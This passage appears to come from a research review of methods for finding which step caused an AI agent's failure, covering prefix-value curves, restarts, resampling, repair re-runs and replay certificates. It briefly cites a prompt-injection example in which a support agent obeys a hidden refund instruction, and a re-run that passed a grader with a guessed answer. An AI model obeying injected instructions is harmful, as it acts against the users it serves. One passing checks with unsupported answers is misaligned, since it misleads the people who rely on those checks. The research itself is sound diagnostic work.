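Gradual losses are hard to attribute to one step. For the main agent, the simulated repeats found the same largest drop in 39% of sudden failures and 22% of gradual ones. For the weaker agent, the figures were 66% and 12%. If four steps each account for about a quarter of the loss, a benchmark that accepts only one of them will reject three equally good answers.

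The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the main agent's runs. In 35 of the 47 failures, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. Of the steps with the largest drop, 81% only read or searched files, compared with 75% of all steps. Edits made up 31% of the steps that judges named but only 6% of the largest drops. The agent has often adopted a wrong idea several steps before an edit puts it into the code.

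### Scoring a tool by the loss it finds

Instead of requiring one exact step, Shen and colleagues score an answer by the share of the total loss that lies near it. If a tool names step m and we allow a margin of k steps, the *value captured* is

VCₖ(m) = max(0, V(hₘ₋₁₋ₖ) − V(hₘ₊ₖ)) / (V(h₀) − V(h_T))

where T is the last step. In the four-step example with no margin, naming step 2 captures 0.45/0.75, or 60% of the loss, and naming step 3 captures 7%. With a margin of one step, naming step 3 captures 93%, because the window then covers steps 2 to 4. The same margin is much stricter on real runs, which had a median length of 75 steps.

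The table compares this score with the usual kind of benchmark score, which measures agreement with other judges' labels. Both scores allow a margin of one step. GPT-6 Luna is a small model that Shen and colleagues included for contrast.

| Method | Value captured | Agreement with other judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.07 | 0.30 |
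| Always the first edit | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Always the first step | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Random step | 0.04 | – |

GPT-6 Luna agrees most with the other judges but captures less than half as much of the loss as the two leading models. A rule that names the first edit without reading anything else does as well as GPT-6 Luna and better than o3. Across nine methods, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.56, where 1 means the same order.

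Even the two leading models capture only 7% of the loss with no margin, while in the median run the best single step would have captured 39%. The score also doesn't penalize false alarms, and both models blamed a step in most of the successful decoys. Shen and colleagues scored only language models, one human annotator and simple rules, but they released the curves. Other tools that name steps, such as SOAP, could therefore be scored on the same failures without step labels.

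*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by whether it leads to a repair. A model reads a failed run, names a step and supplies one replacement action. The original agent then continues from there. The score is the gain in success rate over a placebo that repeats the agent's own action. On 62 failures by agents doing office work for a simulated shop, the highest-scoring of 13 models raised success by 51.3 points, though the study was too small to establish which model was best. One strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it had to make its repair at the last step.

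A repair can reveal a mistake that barely shows in a curve. For the agent that misreads the date 90% of the time, a loss of 0.08 is hard to detect with a few dozen continuations, but correcting the date raises its chance of success from 0.08 to 0.80. However, the tool has to supply a good replacement action, which SOAP and OAT don't do. Canale and Soulis also note that an effective repair may come later than the original cause.

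### Restarting a failing run

An agent that has gone wrong may do better by abandoning the run and starting again. Shen and colleagues define the *restart point* as the first step at which a fresh attempt, using only the steps that remain, has a success rate at least 0.10 higher than continuing. They used the curves and the original runs to estimate what would happen under different rules:

| When to restart | Success on runs that had failed | Success on all runs |
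|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| At the restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| At the largest drop | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| At the point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| At OpenAI o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always after step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In the last column, restarts based on curves appear to help and restarts at judges' labels appear to do harm, partly because of what the comparison assumes. It assumes that the rules based on curves never restart a run that would have succeeded, while each judge restarts successful runs as often as it blamed a step in the decoys. On failed runs alone, restarting at GPT-6.1 Sol's label works slightly better than restarting at the restart point, partly because 17 of the 47 failures have no restart point, so its disadvantage comes from interrupting successful runs. o3 has a different problem, because the steps it names come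 so late that a fresh attempt has few steps left.

Shen and colleagues also ran real restarts, making eight fresh attempts for each of the 30 failures that had a restart point. The agent succeeded in 39% of these attempts, compared with a predicted 45% for restarting and an estimated 26% for continuing. The 39% includes attempts from 13 failures whose "restart point" was before the first step, where restarting and continuing are the same thing. Those attempts succeeded 26% of the time, compared with an estimated 27% for continuing. For the other 17 failures, restarting succeeded 49% of the time and continuing an estimated 25%, so restarting had a larger advantage when there were steps to abandon.

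Restarting the weaker agent at the restart point raised its estimated success by only 0.05. This agent seldom solves a task in few steps, so a fresh start with fewer steps left helps it less.

### Making one decision again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests what happens when the agent makes one decision again. To *resample* step k, the method keeps the earlier steps and has the same agent choose step k again, then finish the run. This is the same as continuing from hₖ₋₁, so the success rate is a prefix value. In the four-step example, resampling steps 1 to 4 gives success rates of 0.75, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.20, respectively.

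Every step appears to matter, because resampling an early step also gives the agent another chance at all the later ones. Shah therefore blames the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically clear effect. This works well when one decision settles the outcome. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and then calls the refund tool. The agent has already decided by the time it calls the tool, so the method blames the decision.

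When the loss is spread over several steps, the point of commitment we find depends on how many continuations we run. In the four-step example, it would be step 4 if we ran enough continuations to distinguish 0.20 from zero. If we ran too few to distinguish either 0.20 or 0.25 from zero, it would be step 2, which accounts for most of the loss.

Shah uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, when several steps cause a failure together. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in a set S keep their recorded actions and the agent chooses all the others again. We fix the steps one at a time in some order and note how much each raises the probability of failure. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

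φᵢ = average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S contains the steps fixed before i

Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong independently 30% of the time. Both went wrong in this run. If the agent redoes both steps, the probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Keeping one of the recorded mistakes raises it to 0.30, and keeping the other as well raises it to 1. A step contributes 0.21 if we keep its mistake first and 0.70 if we keep it second. Averaging over the two orders gives each step 0.455, for a total of 0.91.

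Shah tested the method on an artificial model of this kind with a true total of 0.91. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about 0 for a third that didn't. In another three-step model, where the middle step determined the outcome, resampling correctly identified that step.

Prefix values divide the same 0.91 loss differently. The chance of success is 0.91 at the start, 0.70 after the first mistake and 0 after the second, so the second mistake accounts for 77% of the loss. This split is more useful for deciding when to stop a run. A developer choosing what to improve may prefer the equal split, because preventing either mistake would have prevented the failure.

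Three-step models with known probabilities are much simpler than real transcripts, and Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. Calculating Shapley values also requires keeping recorded actions fixed after earlier ones change. If the agent now searches for Friday flights, its recorded purchase of a Saturday ticket no longer makes sense. The calculation would also take a lot of compute. A 60-step run would need about 24,000 continuations, using 50 orders and 8 continuations for each set of fixed steps.

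### What a curve depends on

Even the 331 continuations behind one of Shen and colleagues' curves could take many hours to run. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters needs 3 to 6 seconds for each step. If a continuation averages 40 steps, one curve would take 11 to 22 hours at that speed, unless the continuations run in parallel. *ProAct* saves this time in the game 2048 by continuing with random moves, but random commands would almost never repair software. Skipping the third stage of Shen and colleagues' search and the checks on judges' labels reduces the number of continuations to 147, but the simulated repeats then find the same largest drop only 16% of the time.

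The number of steps left also affects the curve. Of the main agent's continuations, 31% failed because they ran out of steps, so part of a late drop may be due to having fewer steps left rather than to a bad decision. Shen and colleagues repeated the first stage on ten failures, this time allowing the full 100 steps from every point. The largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position in six cases and moved later in the other four. For the weaker agent, it moved later in all ten.

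Robot researchers have the same difficulty. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) restores a simulated robot's state and runs four continuations from each point, but excludes points of no return after step 420 of 520 because the robot may run out of time. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) deals with the problem by comparing a set of continuations from an error with a set that first undoes it, with the same number of steps left in both. If at most 25% of the first set and at least 50% of the second succeed, the error was avoidable but too serious to recover from.

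A curve also applies only to the agent it was measured on. A stronger agent might notice and correct a wrong booking number, so the same step wouldn't lower its chance of success. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites a finding that a stronger model's estimates of whether a step helped or hurt matched a weaker agent's actual continuations only 66 to 72% of the time. Developers therefore can't safely use one agent's curves to debug another, and may need new curves after updating the model.

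Finally, many failures have no useful curve, because if an agent never solves a task, its chance of success is zero from the start and no step can lower it. Only 84 of the main agent's 380 or so failures, about 22%, came from tasks that Shen and colleagues considered suitable. When the agent never solves a task, a person or a stronger model may still find a mistake and propose a repair, and continuing from the corrected step would test whether the repair works.

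## When does a re-run give the wrong verdict?

A run can succeed after we correct a suspected step and let the agent continue, even if that step didn't cause the original failure. The agent might have succeeded from there without the correction, or the same correction might have worked just as well at another step.

### Rescued by luck

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, ask a language model for K small corrections to each step of a failed run. They hold a step responsible if at least one of the K corrected runs succeeds. Suppose the step is harmless, and the agent succeeds with probability q from that point whatever the correction says. If the tries are independent, the chance of blaming the step is

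1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

With q = 0.2 and five tries, this probability is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Bonagiri and colleagues use three tries in their main experiments and five in some additional ones. The table shows how often a harmless step would be blamed under their rule and under a stricter rule that requires two successes in three tries.

| Chance of success anyway | Any of 3 succeeds | Any of 5 succeeds | At least 2 of 3 succeed |
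|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 1% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 10% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 50% |

In a run with ten harmless steps and q = 0.2, about five of them would be blamed after three tries each. Bonagiri and colleagues write that most repaired runs have only one or two responsible steps. That is hard to reconcile with one of their additional experiments, on 100 failed runs at school arithmetic, where 615 steps (about six per run) had at least two successful corrections out of five. Their measure of precision can't settle this, because it counts a blamed step as correct if some correction of it leads to success, which is also the condition for blaming it.

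As with planted errors, continuing from the same step *without* a change shows how much of the result is luck. *Repairs for Whom?* subtracts one success rate from the other to get the *net gain* of a repair:

net gain = P(success | corrected action) − P(success | original action)

Suppose we run five continuations with the correction and five without, and blame the step only if the corrected ones succeed at least three more times. With q = 0.2 throughout, we then blame a harmless step about 2% of the time instead of 67%. However, we also miss some real causes. A correction that raises the success rate from 20% to 80% passes this test only 68% of the time.

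Ma and colleagues use the two-out-of-three rule in DoVer, their debugging method for multi-agent systems. A language model splits a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan and names a suspected mistake in each part. It then rewrites the plan, or an instruction from the orchestrator to another agent, and the system continues from there three times. If at least two continuations succeed, the diagnosis counts as validated. DoVer validated 15% and 16% of the diagnoses on the two groups of Who&When tasks, and 35% on a set of easier GAIA tasks.

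DoVer doesn't compare its edited re-runs with unedited ones, but the agents' first attempts give a rough idea of how often a re-run might succeed by luck. The agents had solved only 5 of the 57 Who&When tasks, or 9%. At that rate, at least two of three re-runs would succeed about 2% of the time, so luck probably explains little of the 15% and 16%. On the easier tasks, the agents had solved 19 of 45, or 42%. If they still had a 40% chance on the tasks they failed, at least two of three unedited re-runs would succeed 35% of the time, so luck could account for the whole validated share. Their real chance is probably lower, because the failed tasks tend to be harder, but we can't tell how much lower without unedited re-runs.

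In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often failed runs succeed by chance when re-run, using 536 failures by three multi-agent systems doing web tasks. When the systems started again from scratch, up to three times and with no guidance, they succeeded on 6.9% of these tasks. They succeeded on 4.3% when given the model's own reflections on its failed answer and 3.7% when given a critic's advice, so the feedback doesn't appear to have helped. Luan and colleagues also re-ran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once, even though the temperature was 0.

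The task in one of the rescued runs was to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The web pages the system had extracted didn't contain the data. On the re-run, the system answered 30% based on general weather patterns, stated that it had done so, and passed. The outcome label changed even though the original problem remained.

### Repairs that carry a hint

In the airline run, the passenger wants to fly on Friday, but the agent searches for Saturday flights at step 3. Suppose someone replaces the harmless false note at step 1 with "Search only for Friday flights." The agent now books the right flight every time, whereas the unedited run always fails. Step 1 therefore has the largest possible net gain, even though the false note there didn't cause the failure. Using the same sentence at step 2, 3 or 4 would also have fixed the run.

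A *wrong-step control*, which inserts the same message at a step nobody suspects, can detect this. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time with no message, 70% with the message at the suspected step and 65% with it at the control step, the choice of step accounts for only 5 of the 60 points gained. The control step shouldn't come much later than the suspected one. A reminder about Friday that arrives after the agent has used up the passenger's one change will fail only because it is too late.

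*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a suspected step by inserting a repair message written for that diagnosis and running the agent again. If the outcome changes, it uses this as evidence to refine its choice of step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the study includes both a wrong-step control and a placebo message. However, the repairs ran at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2, so they differ in randomness as well as in the message.

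The corrections in *CausalFlow* can strongly hint at the correct final answer, because the model that writes them sees that answer, though it is told not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues withheld the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% on hard web-search questions and from 65% to 59% on medical ones, but didn't fall on arithmetic or programming. Also, on three of the four benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the agent would have succeeded after the correction, and the agent never actually continued from the corrected step.

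Wang and colleagues labelled the 102 coding failures in *TrajAudit* and checked 30 of the labels by re-running. The annotators wrote a replacement for the labelled step without looking at the reference solution, and the agent continued from there. All 30 runs succeeded. This is unlikely to be luck, since unedited runs would need a success rate above 90% to have even a 5% chance of 30 successes in a row. But the replacements may have worked as hints, because some supplied a corrected diagnosis of the bug or a corrected plan, which might have helped several steps earlier or later too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't prove the labelled step was the only cause. Correcting a nearby step in the same 30 runs would have shown how much the location mattered.

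Luan and colleagues' most successful repair method leaves the same question open. It detects symptoms such as repeated actions or unresolved errors, rewinds to the suspicious step and gives the agent advice suited to the symptom. This rescued 20.2% of the failures in one try, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step and 1.3% for one at the last step. But those two interventions came without advice about symptoms, so Luan and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of choosing the step from the effect of the advice.

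A failed repair is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have been unable to carry it out. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, the diagnosis was that the orchestrator had got stuck in planning and never called on the browsing agent. The repair told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article to find a reference. The agent had no tool for this, so it scrolled down one screen and failed again. Ma and colleagues class such results as inconclusive, and between 29% and 67% of their tests ended this way. After they added a scrolling tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of these cases.

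They call a diagnosis refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two of the three runs and still make little progress. Even this test can reject a correct diagnosis. If a run contains two serious mistakes and the agent tends to repeat the second, correcting the first won't make the run succeed.

### Letting another model finish the run

A prefix value applies only to the agent that produced it, and so does the verdict on a repair. *Repairs for Whom?* measures the loss from ignoring this. For each failed run, it lists candidate repairs at three points, then selects one using the agent's own continuations and another using a substitute agent's. It compares the net gains of the two choices when the original agent carries them out.

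The main tests used 60 failures by a Qwen2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Choosing repairs based on five continuations per candidate by the larger Qwen2.5-14B, rather than on the agent's own continuations, lowered the agent's success rate by 25 percentage points. Adding more continuations by the larger model helped slowly, and twenty per candidate were only about as useful as one by the agent.

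Part of the reason is that a stronger model may already succeed where the weaker one needs help, so the most useful repair appears to gain nothing. But the models also differed in which repairs worked better for them. In 37 runs where their results had favoured different repairs, new continuations showed that each model still did better, on average, with the repair its earlier results had favoured.

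Continuations by the larger model and by the agent itself also differ on where the repair should go. In a smaller set of 30 ALFWorld failures, all chosen because some single repair helped, the two gave the same best repair point in 32% of runs. Splitting the agent's own continuations in half and comparing the halves gave agreement in 62%, so chance explains much of the disagreement but not all of it.

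Even a later version of the same agent can be a poor substitute for the original. After one round of training on repairs that had worked, repairs chosen using the trained model's continuations lowered its predecessor's performance by 55 to 60 points. The trained model no longer needed help in most of the places where its predecessor did, so its continuations barely distinguished between the repairs. A developer who updates an agent can't assume its old repair labels still hold.

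Even with the right agent, a re-run can give the wrong verdict if the rule for accepting repairs is too loose. *Repairs for Whom?* applied rules modelled on DoVer, *CausalFlow* and AgenTracer to the agent's own continuations. These rules accept any repair that passes and don't rank those that do, so the repairs they selected were 23 to 58 points worse than the best ones found by comparing net gains.

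### Snapshots that leave something out

All these comparisons assume that the restored run starts in the same state the original run was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. They saved 24 states partway through a task, restored each one five times and had a fixed script finish the task. The five copies of a state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

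The saved and restored states were identical byte for byte, but the snapshot didn't record how many random numbers the original run had already used. A computer generates these numbers in an order fixed by a starting value, the *seed*. Suppose a tool call fails when the next number is below 0.05, and the sequence begins 0.70, 0.03, 0.90, 0.40. If the original run had used two numbers before the snapshot, its next two calls draw 0.90 and 0.40 and both succeed. Every restored copy starts again at 0.70, so its second call draws 0.03 and fails. Because all the copies fail in the same way, comparing them with one another would never reveal the mistake.

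When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the random number sequence, all 24 restored states matched the original run. Repeating the recorded steps from the beginning, as Shen and colleagues do for their coding runs, also worked in all 24 cases because it draws the same random numbers.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard. Anyone who says that an agent failed because of something in its history should continue the same agent from the same restored state with only that part of the history changed. They should also publish a *replay certificate*, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the original. What has to agree depends on the claim:

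- A claim about what would have happened in this particular run needs restored runs that follow the original exactly when nothing in the history is changed.
- A claim about a success rate, such as a prefix value, only needs restored runs to succeed as often as the original agent would from that point, within a margin fixed in advance.

The standard also requires evidence that the check can detect a bad restoration. Pakhomov and Nijkamp altered single fields in their own snapshots 45 times, and the check detected all 45 changes. But it couldn't have detected that the position in the random sequence was missing, because the snapshot had no field for it.

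Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that DoVer, CausalFlow, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay all lack such a certificate, but this doesn't mean that those four gave wrong results. Their own experiment used no language model, only a script that retried each failed call until it worked. The final grade was the same in all 24 states, so checking outcomes alone would have suggested a perfect restoration. A real agent might change its plan after a failed call, but nobody has measured how often this changes the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet applied the full standard to an agent.

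A small test supports the warning that exact agreement may be impossible for hosted models. When identical requests with the same seed were sent to a model hosted by another company, none of the four repeated answers matched. A self-hosted model reproduced all 34 of its answers.

Deliberately sharing random numbers can be useful. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tests corrections to a simulated robot's decisions by restoring the moment before a suspected mistake. It holds disturbances such as unstable grasps fixed across the alternatives it compares, so a correction can't do better merely because an object happened not to slip. However, five continuations with the same disturbances are not five independent tests, and a correction that works under one set of disturbances may fail under another.

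### Which failures reach the test

Canale and Soulis built ReplayRCA to deal with most of these problems. It scores a diagnosis by how much its replacement action helps. To restore a run, the program repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte. The original agent then continues five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. The program deletes free-text explanations from the replacement so that the diagnosing model can't use them to pass information to the agent. The model can still supply information by making the agent open a document it had skipped, and about half of the replacements did something like this.

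In one failed run, the agent paid a customer's refunds but sent an incomplete email. Thirteen models diagnosed it, and their answers included these:

| Replacement | Success with it | Success with the original action | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

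The first two replacements both worked, even though they were nine steps apart, so a positive net gain doesn't identify a unique cause. The third replacement made things worse, which could be detected only by comparing it with the original action.

Across all runs, continuing from a random step with the agent's own action succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, someone could have attributed that success to a useless diagnosis. Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often each chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth on net gain, although the differences in net gain between models were too small to establish an order.

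In a second test, five models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it took effect. Each model intervened in nearly all of the 62 runs that were heading for failure and in 1 to 8 of the 25 that were heading for success. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of the failing runs by 30.6 percentage points, compared with 45.2 when it could read each complete run and knew that the run had failed. Three other models took both tests and showed no clear difference between the two.

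These results apply only to an unusual kind of failure. Canale and Soulis started with 124 clean failures from 792 attempts. They kept the 78 tasks where the agent failed again in at least one of two new attempts, then narrowed these to the 62 runs that rarely recovered when the agent continued from its first irreversible action. This reduces the effect of luck, but it also removes half of the failures, including most one-off slips. With a stronger agent, the same procedure found only three repeatable failures in 210 attempts, and none qualified because all three recovered in at least 60% of continuations.

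Other studies leave out some failures for technical reasons. Luan and colleagues' replay stops as soon as a request differs from the recorded one. Ma and colleagues couldn't restore the published Who&When runs, which contain messages but not the system's state, so they collected new failures on the same tasks. In their mathematics test, the model proposed a repair for only 141 of 214 failures. It proposed none for some of the others because it wrongly concluded that there was no mistake. The reported success rate of 49% covers only attempts on the 141 failures with a proposed repair.

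Leaving out runs that can't be restored can make a tool's measured accuracy very misleading. Suppose a tool examines 100 failures, 60 can be restored, and re-running confirms its answer in 45. The tool appears to be right 75% of the time, but its accuracy over all 100 could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on the other 40. Those 40 probably aren't a random sample, because a run that depends on live websites is harder to restore than one that only edits local files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want a replay certificate to state how many restorations the researchers attempted and how many failed.
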